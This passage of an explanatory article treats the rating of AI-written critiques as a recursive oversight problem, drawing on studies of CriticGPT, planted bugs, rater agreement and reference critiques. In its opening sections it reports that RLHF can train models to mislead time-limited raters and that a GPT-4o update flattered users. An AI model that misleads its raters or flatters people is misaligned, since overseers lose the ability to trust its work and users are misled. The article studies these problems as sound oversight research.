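# Rating critiques as a recursive oversight problem

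## What rating a critique involves, and how the regress begins

Human ratings shape much of the final behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People score what a model writes, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of writing that scored well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as models produce longer programs, harder proofs and summaries of documents that the raters have no time to read. One remedy is to have a model point out flaws in the work. Somebody must then decide whether those criticisms are right, which can be as hard as judging the work itself.

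### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate the responses, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Human ratings are too slow and expensive to get at every step, so developers usually collect a limited number and train a reward model on them to predict the rating a person would give. The reward model's scores then replace human ratings for the rest of training.

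*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. $R^*$ is what the developers actually want, such as whether a program is correct. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person with limited time gives. $R^{\text{train}}$ is an approximation of that rating that is easier to obtain, typically a reward model's score, and it is the only one of the three that training directly raises. If raters regularly overlook some kind of flaw, the flaw doesn't lower $R^{\text{human}}$, so the reward model learns not to penalize it and training doesn't discourage it. If the flaw also makes an answer look better, training encourages it.

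OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had released it because it did well in standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that user feedback had probably amplified it.

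The controlled evidence is more disputed. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that raters approved was about 24 percentage points higher on the stories and 18 higher on the programs. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll attribute much of this increase to faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that some 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They re-ran one setting with both faults fixed, a newer model and some smaller changes, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human raters.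 They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the existence of that incentive is better supported than the size of its effect.

### Asking a model for critiques

Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Critiques are one such method. A critique is a written claim that an answer has a particular flaw, where "answer" covers any output under judgment: a proof, a program, a summary, a plan. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries, and they set the work out as a series of tasks in which each takes in the output of the one before:

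| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | question | answer |
| Critique | question, answer | critique |
| Helpfulness | question, answer, critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |

In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve, and the answer given is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the story is about Minecraft), and this critique is labeled helpful.

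People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Saunders and colleagues state openly that their method assumes evaluating this kind of help is easier than evaluating the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out should take less effort than finding it.

The yes or no in the last row of the table comes from a judge, the person or model whose verdict counts as final at that level. Ground truth is the correct verdict, whatever the judge decides. For some artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, Saunders and colleagues could compute the ground truth with a short program. For summaries they had only their labelers' opinions, and they concede that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

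### What the judge has to decide

Suppose the question asks for a Python function that computes the median of a list of numbers, and a model answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The function puts the numbers in order and picks the one at the halfway position. Python counts positions from zero and `//` divides and rounds down, so a list of three numbers yields position 1, which is the middle. A list of four yields position 2, the third-smallest number. The usual median of four numbers is the average of the two in the middle, so the function is wrong for every even-length list whose two middle values differ. Four critics look at it and write:

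- "For [1,2,3,4] it returns 3, not 2.5."
- "It changes the caller's list."
- "Edge cases are handled badly."
- "No flaws."

A single yes or no on any of these combines three judgments that can have different answers. The judge has to decide whether the critique is valid, meaning that the claimed flaw is really there. The judge also has to decide how severe the flaw is, meaning how much it reduces the worth of the answer, and whether the critique is complete or missed something worse.

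Researchers who collect ratings of critiques have found that they need to rate different qualities separately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who trained a code critic called CriticGPT, consider two possible critiques of the same faulty program in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor complaints, both true. It is unclear which deserves the higher score, so they asked raters separately about comprehensiveness, about invented bugs and nitpicks, and about overall helpfulness. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) also collected separate ratings, for 951 critiques of philosophical and political texts. One critique objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, still rewards strategic voting. On a scale from 0 to 1,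 four raters scored its correctness at 0.96 or higher and its overall worth at 0.35 or lower. They agreed that the objection was true but did not undermine most of the case for approval voting.

Severity needs its own scale. Saunders and colleagues used four grades, from minor to critical, each meant to be about twice as bad as the one below. Some designs leave severity out on purpose. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), an automated checker decides whether a reviewer's complaint about a manuscript is true and is told to ignore whether it is important or fair.

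### Four critiques of one line of code

The critique about [1,2,3,4] is the easiest to rate. In under a minute, the judge can run the function, see that it returns 3, and work out that the two middle numbers average 2.5. The judge still needs to know what the question asked for, because 3 would be correct for `median_high`, a function in Python's standard library. Severity takes more thought because it depends on the input. On thousands of closely spaced measurements, the two middle values nearly coincide and the error hardly matters, but for [0, 100] the function returns 100 when the median is 50. To judge completeness, the judge has to check the code for other problems, such as a crash on an empty list. Whether a crash is worse than a wrong number that nobody notices depends on where the function will run.

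"It changes the caller's list" is false, but an experienced programmer might say it. Python has two common ways to sort. A list's own `sort` method rearranges the list itself, while `sorted`, which this function uses, builds a new one. A judge who knows the difference rejects the critique at once. One who doesn't can pass in [3,1,2] and print the list afterwards to see that it hasn't changed. But a judge who half remembers the difference may wrongly accept the critique without testing it. One problem McAleese and colleagues list with rating free-form critiques is that contractors may struggle to confirm or reject obscure claims.

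A false critique can even earn full marks if the scoring considers only the critic's conclusion. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In its benchmark, a model writes an analysis of an answer and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Only the verdict is compared with the ground truth. This makes scoring easy and objective, and the verdict is indirect evidence of the quality of the analysis. But a critic who called the median function incorrect for the false reason that it changes the caller's list would be scored as successful, because the function is incorrect.

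The critique "Edge cases are handled badly" gives the judge no specific input to run, so the judge must first think of an edge case. A judge who tries the empty list will probably mark the critique valid, even though the judge, rather than the critic, found the failing case. Another judge may try a list with one element, find that the function works, and mark the critique invalid. Neither has made an obvious mistake. Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their critique writers to be as specific as possible and to raise one issue at a time. Cooper and colleagues have raters score clarity separately. One of their two formulas for scoring models ignores a rater's correctness and strength ratings if the rater found the critique very unclear, since a rater who cannot understand a claim is unlikely to rate it reliably.

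A critic can return "No flaws", which strictly is not a critique because it names no flaw, but someone still has to score it. A judge who already has the list [1,2,3,4] can reject it immediately, but a judge without a counterexample has to review the function from scratch and, after finding nothing, still cannot be sure it has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues gave their labelers this task. When none of the model's critiques of a summary was helpful, they asked whether any helpful critique existed. When some were helpful, they asked whether the labeler had a substantively different and better one. To answer either question, labelers had to look for critiques themselves, which repeats the critic's job.

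These costs matter in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own software, and they want it to report findings that maximise

$$pS - (1-p)F - V$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the reported flaw is real, $S$ is the harm avoided by catching it, $F$ is the damage from a false alarm, and $V$ is the effort the reader spends checking the report. The critique about [1,2,3,4] does well because it takes almost no effort to check. The one about edge cases is hard to check, which lowers its score even if its writer had a real bug in mind. The formula scores one finding at a time and has no term for completeness. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted missing somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

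### The regress

The difficulty can now take the form of an argument.

1. A critique improves oversight only if people can trust the rating it receives. A judge who accepts a false critique, or rejects a true one, can leave matters worse than before.
2. A rating is a judgment, and it can be wrong.
3. To find out whether a rating is wrong, someone has to make a further judgment about it.
4. That further judgment is a judgment too, so steps 2 and 3 apply to it in turn.

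A reasoned judgment on whether a critique is right is itself a critique, called a second-order critique. It can be critiqued in turn, and the resulting series of critiques is the regress.

The first step matters more when the ratings feed back into training. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic the way chatbots are trained. They sampled critiques, had contractors rate them, trained a reward model on the ratings, and optimised the critic against it. A critic trained this way learns to write critiques that raters approve of. The gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$ that the critic was brought in to address can therefore reappear one level up, between critiques that convince raters and critiques that are true.

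For the second step, Cooper and colleagues give an example of a rating that looks well reasoned but is wrong. The critique being rated is about a puzzle argument that seems to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a moral belief without endorsing it. Three human experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness, with a paragraph explaining each score. Anyone deciding which rating to believe has to assess those explanations, and is then writing a critique of a critique.

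The experts also revisited their own ratings. When two of them differed widely, they discussed the case, and sometimes one added a revised rating. The main rater also reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest AI raters. Trębacz and colleagues met the third step in another form. They tested their code reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and it caught many of them even with little compute. With more compute, the reviewer might also report something new, and they acknowledge that the test cannot establish whether the new finding is correct without more human input.

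Ratings can still be useful despite this regress. If two people disagree about whether the function returns 3 for [1,2,3,4], a third can run it again, and few people would ask for a fourth. But the argument implies that adding more judgments that are equally doubtful doesn't make a rating more trustworthy. Recursive reward modeling and debate are attempts to make the later judgments easier than the earlier ones. Recursive reward modeling uses trained AI assistants to help people evaluate harder work, and in debate, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

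Philosophers have long known a similar regress about what justifies a belief, since every reason seems to need a further reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, the chain of reasons can go on without end, return to a reason already used, or stop at a belief that needs no further support. Most philosophers since Aristotle have chosen the last option, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes, finite beings cannot complete an infinitely long chain of reasoning.

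## When judging a critique is as hard as judging the answer

The regress would do little harm if each judgment were easier than the one it checks, because we would soon reach a judgment that nobody doubts. Some critiques do make the next judgment easier, but others are provably at least as hard to rate as the answer is to judge.

### Rating "no flaws"

Suppose that "no flaws" counts as a critique, so that a critic who finds nothing can report it. Let $J(q,a,c)$ be a judge's rating of critique $c$ of answer $a$ to question $q$, and suppose the judge rates every critique correctly. Then

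$$J(q,a,\text{"no flaws"})=\text{right}\iff a\text{ has no flaws}$$

Anyone can write the critique "no flaws" without reading the answer, but rating that critique correctly requires determining whether the answer is flawless. Rating critiques is therefore, in general, at least as hard as judging answers. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. If only serious flaws matter, the same argument works with "no serious flaws".

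The argument concerns a judge who is never wrong. Most critiques may still be easy to rate, with only a few, such as "no flaws", being hard. Saunders and colleagues ruled out "no flaws" as a critique by making their model name a flaw even when the answer was perfect. They also trained the model to predict whether an answer had any flaws. They suggested using this prediction to decide when to ask for a critique, but making the prediction means judging the answer.

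Judging whether a set of critiques is complete raises the "no flaws" problem again. An empty set is complete exactly when the answer has no serious flaws. If the set contains some critiques, the judge can imagine the answer with those flaws repaired and ask whether any serious ones remain. With the median function, the critique about [1,2,3,4] doesn't help the judge find other bugs.

This problem arises in practice. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), AI agents propose results in economic theory and another model attacks them. A result that survives has withstood only the attacks that were tried, and if both models wrongly accept a lemma, the error will never draw an objection. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of critiques that models had written about the work of AI agents. Annotators reviewed an agent's work only if a model had flagged an error in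 it, because reviewing unflagged work would have meant doing the original evaluation, which the critiques were supposed to save them. The ratings therefore measure how often the models were right when they objected, but not how much they missed.

Checking whether a specific claimed flaw is real is therefore the only part of the judge's task that can be easier than judging the answer.

### Recognising a flaw that someone else found

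The case for optimism is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check, even if it takes very long to find. "This answer has a flaw" is such a problem whenever the critic can show the flaw in a form that is quick to check. "This answer has no flaws" belongs to the mirror-image class, co-NP, in which only a "no" is sure to come with such a proof. The optimistic view and the reduction are compatible because they are about different claims.

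Good evidence supports the optimistic view. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labelers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and those who saw model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI models. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct, which suggests that experts could confirm problems other experts had not mentioned.

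A judge doesn't know in advance whether the flaw a critique points to is real. If it isn't, the judge has to refute the critique, which may take much more work than recognising a real flaw. Sometimes a critique also raises a question as hard as the original. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Evaluating an answer may raise complex economic questions, and evaluating the answers to those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

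### What it takes to check different claims

How much the judge saves depends on what would confirm the claim and what would refute it.

| Claim | To confirm it | To reject it |
|---|---|---|
| "It fails on this input" | run the input | run the input |
| "This step does not follow" | show a case where the step fails | supply a justification for the step |
| "Something important is missing" | search the whole answer, and decide that the thing matters | point to where it is, or show that the answer doesn't need it |
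| "This flaw is serious" | agree on a standard and apply it | agree on a standard and apply it |

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also sorts critiques by type of claim and requires critics to supply different evidence for each.

The optimistic view that critiques are easier to judge than answers holds best for counterexamples, because one test can settle whether the critique is right. In one of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, a model adds 505579 and 900050 and answers 1505629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, a judge only has to add 5 and 9 in that column and make sure that nothing carries over from the column to its right. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than answers, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that critiques are easier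 to evaluate elsewhere.

Suppose a critic objects that a line in a proof doesn't follow from the lines above. A judge who sees why it follows can reject the objection, but one who doesn't has to work out whether there is no justification or they just failed to think of it. The critic can help by giving a case in which the earlier lines are true and the disputed line is false, but that turns the objection into a counterexample. People can also disagree about how much a proof may leave to the reader.

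Even answer keys can be wrong about such claims. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases in which a model rejected a mathematical proof that the dataset's annotators had marked correct. The official scoring counted all these objections as mistakes, but manual review found that most of those from GPT-5-mini or stronger models identified real, critical errors that the annotators had missed. Many smaller models did raise large numbers of unwarranted objections. In some other cases, whether the proof contained an error depended entirely on the grader's criteria.

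**Missing considerations.** A false claim that a *named* thing is missing is fairly easy to refute. One AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study objected that a paper on air pollution in China failed to correct a known bias in climate models. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 describe the correction and give its equation, which anyone can confirm by reading those lines. Had the objection been true, there would have been no lines to cite, and the judge would have had to read the paper and its supplements to be sure. The scientists made 37 comments about AI reviewers claiming that something was missing when it was in the paper.

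If no critique names what is missing from an answer, the judge has to think of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review the lists. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. A reviewer can check an added item directly, but has to work out the list again to find an omitted one. The models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which is old by now, and the main experiments gave models no time to reason. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the related gap between judging single items and writing the whole list almost vanished for lists determined by a simple rule.

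Specific instructions can also help, but some increase false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors in a chain of reasoning for both people and models to detect. A model with a generic prompt detected 31% of them. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%, while false alarms on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but also caused false alarms on half of the sound examples. A source document can also make omissions easier to search for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies AI-written clinical notes, where a reviewer can take candidate omissions from the source instead of imagining them.

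A judge may accept every fact in a critique and still not know how to rate its severity or value. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer complained that a particle physics paper from CERN lacked the documentation outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because CERN collaborations keep such material internal and don't expect authors to publish it. A critic could reasonably reply that this custom is the problem, and reading the paper more carefully wouldn't settle the disagreement. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, 100 were about ignoring a field's norms or making excessive demands.

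### How far raters agree

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques for helpfulness, and about as often when comparing summaries. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. If critiques were generally easier to judge than answers, one would expect people to agree about them more.

Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, since two labelers can fall for the same misleading critique. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this risk and partly tested for it. They asked the people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries, and who therefore knew where the flaws were hidden, to check the critiques that labelers had submitted. These writers judged 73% of the critiques valid when labelers had worked alone and 71% when labelers had used the model's suggestions. Assistance did little harm to validity, but more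 than a quarter of the critiques failed the check either way.

Scientific peer review shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews. Evaluators of the same review disagreed 28 to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. In a randomized trial, the researchers also padded ten reviews with repeated and empty text, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. The padding raised the overall rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, coverage rose the most, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the longer reviews covered nothing more, which suggests that ratings of completeness may be unreliable.

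In a smaller comparison, from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students agreed less often about which critiques were better than about which answers were better after models had revised them in response to critiques. Pairs of students agreed 58.5 to 63% of the time about the critiques and 73.5 to 79.5% of the time about the revised answers.

All of these studies except the authors' check measured overall preference or quality, which mixes validity with severity and completeness. Measurements from 2026 separate these qualities. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators gave each critique one of three labels: right about the location and the reason, right about the location only, or wrong to object. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the annotators were experienced data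 scientists who had practised together, and the figure comes from only 15 pieces of agent work. In the full set of 1,131 critiques, 49% were right about both the location and the reason, 26% flagged the right place but gave a poor reason, and 25% should not have been raised.

In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-grade scale. The scientists considered most criticisms correct, so two people who marked them at random in the same proportions would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which is less affected by lopsided ratings and comes out at 0.82. For oversight, though, the rare incorrect criticisms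 matter most, because the judge's job is to catch them. If both scientists were equally strict, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ordering for reviews of machine learning papers. Experts' ratings correlated at 0.64 on whether a criticism rested on correct premises and at 0.56 on its severity. Even the proportion of critiques judged valid varies greatly with who rates them and how. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study accepted 82 to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms as correct. In *PaperCritic*, GPT-5.4 rated 23,000 human and AI criticisms and accepted 55%, counting uncertain cases as failures.

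Models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study 87.9% of the time on correctness and 56.7% on significance. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated slightly more with those of Ryu and colleagues' experts than the experts' ratings did with each other. Using models makes ratings much cheaper, but their agreement with experts doesn't show who is right when raters differ, and models have the same difficulty judging severity as people do.

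*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on programs already known to be correct or incorrect, so their accuracy could be measured. Judges read arguments about a program and decided whether each argument had reached the right verdict. Experts scored an F1 of 0.89 (the score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), and the best model scored 0.97. Experts who judged programs from the same collection directly scored 0.98, so the arguments don't seem to have made their task easier, though the two tests contained different mixes of right and wrong cases. A judge can also tell whether an argument's verdict is right by checking the program and ignoring the argument. This doesn't help the judge explain what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. Experts could explain the flaw in 26% of such cases and the best model in 40%.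 Some of these failures may reflect ambiguity in the task, since the experts often disagreed with each other.

It now seems that trained raters can often agree on whether a specific flaw exists, which the 75% figure had left in doubt. But the evidence that critiques are generally easier to judge than answers has not improved since 2022.

### What the judge's accuracy is worth

A made-up example shows how much depends on judging accurately whether critiques are valid. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are bad. A critic must object to every answer, and it names a real flaw in 80% of the bad ones. A judge rates each critique, and the system rejects any answer whose critique the judge considers valid.

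A critic that always objects is a realistic possibility. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that every model tested produced some criticism when asked to review a claim. The claims did contain flaws, but a person who checked 100 of the reviews found that 56 raised concerns without identifying the actual flaw.

In the example, the critic names a real flaw in 24 of the bad answers. The other 6 bad answers and all 70 good ones receive a false critique. If the judge rates validity correctly with probability $v$, whether the critique is true or false, the share of answers that the system classifies correctly is

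$$0.70v + 0.24v + 0.06(1-v) = 0.06 + 0.88v$$

The last term on the left covers the 6 bad answers with false critiques. The system rejects those only if the judge makes a mistake.

| Out of 100 answers | Accept everything | $v=0.75$ | $v=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 70 | 52.5 | 66.5 |
| Bad answers rejected | 0 | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Classified correctly | 70 | 72 | 89.6 |

With a judge who is right 75% of the time, a fairly good critic improves on accepting everything by only two points. Below about 73%, the system does worse than having no critic. At 75%, it catches 19.5 bad answers but rejects 17.5 good ones, which could be worthwhile if accepting a bad answer does far more harm than losing a good one. At 95%, it rejects only 3.5 good answers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a person and a model agreed 95% of the time on whether a review had found the flaw, but both had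 been given a description of the flaw.

The example also assumes that the judge is equally good at accepting true critiques and rejecting false ones. With these numbers, rejecting false ones matters far more, because every good answer depends on it. Kim and colleagues' scientists seem to have agreed least about false criticisms. Even a judge who never makes a mistake about validity reaches only 94%, because in the remaining 6 cases the judge correctly rejects a false critique of a bad answer and the system accepts the answer.

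Saunders and colleagues tried a version of this rule with a model as the judge. Given a misleading summary and an honest one, the system had to pick the honest one by rating how helpful critiques of each were. It did better when it could choose the best of many critiques, but never as well as when the model estimated directly whether each summary contained a flaw. The researchers suspect that their helpfulness ratings favoured nitpicks over serious flaws. If so, the model may have judged well enough whether critiques were valid, but misjudged how serious the flaws were.

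## Flaws known in advance as a standard for rating critiques

The simplest way to stop the regress is to rate critiques on answers whose flaws somebody already knows. If a programmer has put a bug into a function, the judge only has to decide whether a critique describes that bug, which is much easier than working out from scratch whether the critique is right.

### Inserting a bug

McAleese and colleagues collected most of CriticGPT's training data this way. Each contractor started with code that ChatGPT had written and went through four steps:

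1. Edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. Check that a critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise try a trickier bug.
4. Rank three model-written critiques alongside the description from step 2.

In one example, ChatGPT's function makes a list of $n$ separate empty lists. The contractor changes it so that the outer list contains the same empty list $n$ times. The result looks the same when printed, but adding an item to one inner list now adds it to all of them. A critic might object that the function's name isn't very descriptive, which may be fair, but the contractor can see at once that the critique misses the bug.

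McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the third step, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious traces.

Besides the difficulty of checking obscure claims, they give three reasons for not simply rating critiques of unaltered answers. Raters may not notice important problems that a critique leaves out. Style affects which critiques raters prefer. Many answers also have no severe flaw, so critiques of them are less useful for training. A known bug helps most with omissions, because the rater can see, without searching the code, that a critique has missed it.

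The method also lets people grade a critic that is better than they are at finding bugs, because the person who inserted a bug can tell whether the critic has found it. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the altered code. They could run it and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

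### Whether raters agree more

McAleese and colleagues found that, for code with inserted bugs, raters agreed significantly more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

They also checked how often two raters preferred the same critique out of a pair. Raters often disagreed on ordinary code that had received low ratings. Agreement was significantly higher on code with an inserted bug and a description of it. But inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the ones raters had caught in ordinary work, so some of the improvement may come from a more obvious difference between good and bad critiques.

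Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. They measured the drop in performance with GPT-4 in place of human raters, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

Contractors usually rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive.

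### Claims about other bugs

Knowing about one bug doesn't help a rater judge claims about others. CriticGPT commented on four passages of code on average, so a rater who recognised the inserted bug in one comment still had to check the rest. Models invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts did so less often than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as quite high.

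Scoring critics only on the known bug would make this worse, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the right one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real flaws that it finds.

They control the trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

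$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Raising $\lambda$ catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms. They don't know which setting would be best for training a chatbot, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of training data for each setting.

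Better tools can ease the trade-off between precision and recall. OpenAI later found that its automated code reviewer improved on both when it could search the whole repository and run code.

### Flaws marked by experts

Researchers can also ask experts to record the flaws in a set of answers and then test critics against those records. FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, covers medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Some of the flaws were planted. For the science questions, 20 experts, 17 with relevant PhDs, reviewed or rewrote deceptive solutions so that each had a clear first error. Others occurred naturally. Clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to medical questions, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence of the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban.

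With these records, researchers can test whether a critic names the right flaw as well as whether it reaches the right verdict. On the science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same F1 score for verdicts, between 0.69 and 0.70. But GPT-4o named the recorded error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini and 65% for Claude. Part of this gap is because GPT-4o accepted a quarter of the flawed solutions as correct, while the other two accepted fewer than a tenth.

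A Claude model decides whether a critic has named the right flaw. Its instructions are to give credit only if the critic and the expert explicitly mention the same errors. Recchia and colleagues also scored human experts against the records in this way:

| Material | Human expert names the recorded error | Best model does |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about programs | 60% | 77% |
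| Legal arguments | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban arguments | 87% | 87% |

The low human scores have different causes. In the medical test, the clinicians often missed the problem altogether, recognising only 44% of the flawed answers as flawed. For the arguments about programs, the experts recognised 92% of the flawed ones, so they must have lost most of their marks by describing the problem differently from the first expert or by noticing a different problem.

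Even the location of an error can be debatable. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked where the first error was. Its answer matched the recorded location for 91% of the mathematics solutions and 79% of the science ones. The researchers use these figures as a rough estimate of the best score a critic could get, so a score of 70% on the science questions should be compared with 79% rather than 100%.

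### Reference critiques written by a model

Expert records are expensive, so Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, have GPT-4 write the standard instead. Their method, MetaCritique, asks GPT-4 for a reference answer and a reference critique. GPT-4 then splits critiques into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision $s_p$ is the share of the critique's statements that are true, and recall $s_r$ is the share of the reference critique's statements that the critique covers. The overall score is

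$$s_f = \frac{2\,s_p\,s_r}{s_p+s_r}$$

Take the median function again, and suppose the reference critique makes only one point, that the function returns 3 instead of 2.5 for [1,2,3,4]. Counting each sentence as one statement, two critiques would score as follows:

| Critique | Precision | Recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For [1,2,3,4] it returns 3, not 2.5. It changes the caller's list." | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
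| "It crashes on an empty list." | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second critique is entirely true and describes a real flaw, but it scores zero because the flaw isn't in the reference. The first scores two-thirds even though half of it is false.

GPT-4 judges the answer, writes the standard and applies it, so its work needs checking too. Sun and colleagues had postgraduate students check it on 100 answers to questions about reasoning, summaries and similar tasks. Two students rated the reference answers and reference critiques about 6.5 out of 7 on average. Students also labeled each statement as true or false, or as covered or not covered. GPT-4 matched their labels 85 to 89% of the time, about as often as another student did on a smaller sample. GPT-4's overall scores correlated with the scores calculated from the students' labels at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones.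 When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the students used the same references and list of statements as GPT-4, and the researchers combined the students' labels with the same formula. The test therefore measures whether GPT-4 applies the scheme as a person would. If the reference critique omits a flaw, neither score reflects it, and the correlation stays high.

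In a second test that avoids this problem, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers using different critiques. Both human and GPT-4 judges tended to prefer the revisions based on critiques that MetaCritique had scored higher. This is better evidence that the scores track something useful, though it doesn't show that any particular critique received the right score.

The choice of reference may also affect which critics look best. Human-written critiques had the highest precision, at 83%, but their recall was only 61%, and their overall score was lower than GPT-3.5's. They contained about three statements each, compared with seven in GPT-4's references. The human critics may have missed important flaws or left out minor points that GPT-4 tends to include, and recall would be low in either case.

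### Real flaws that nobody listed

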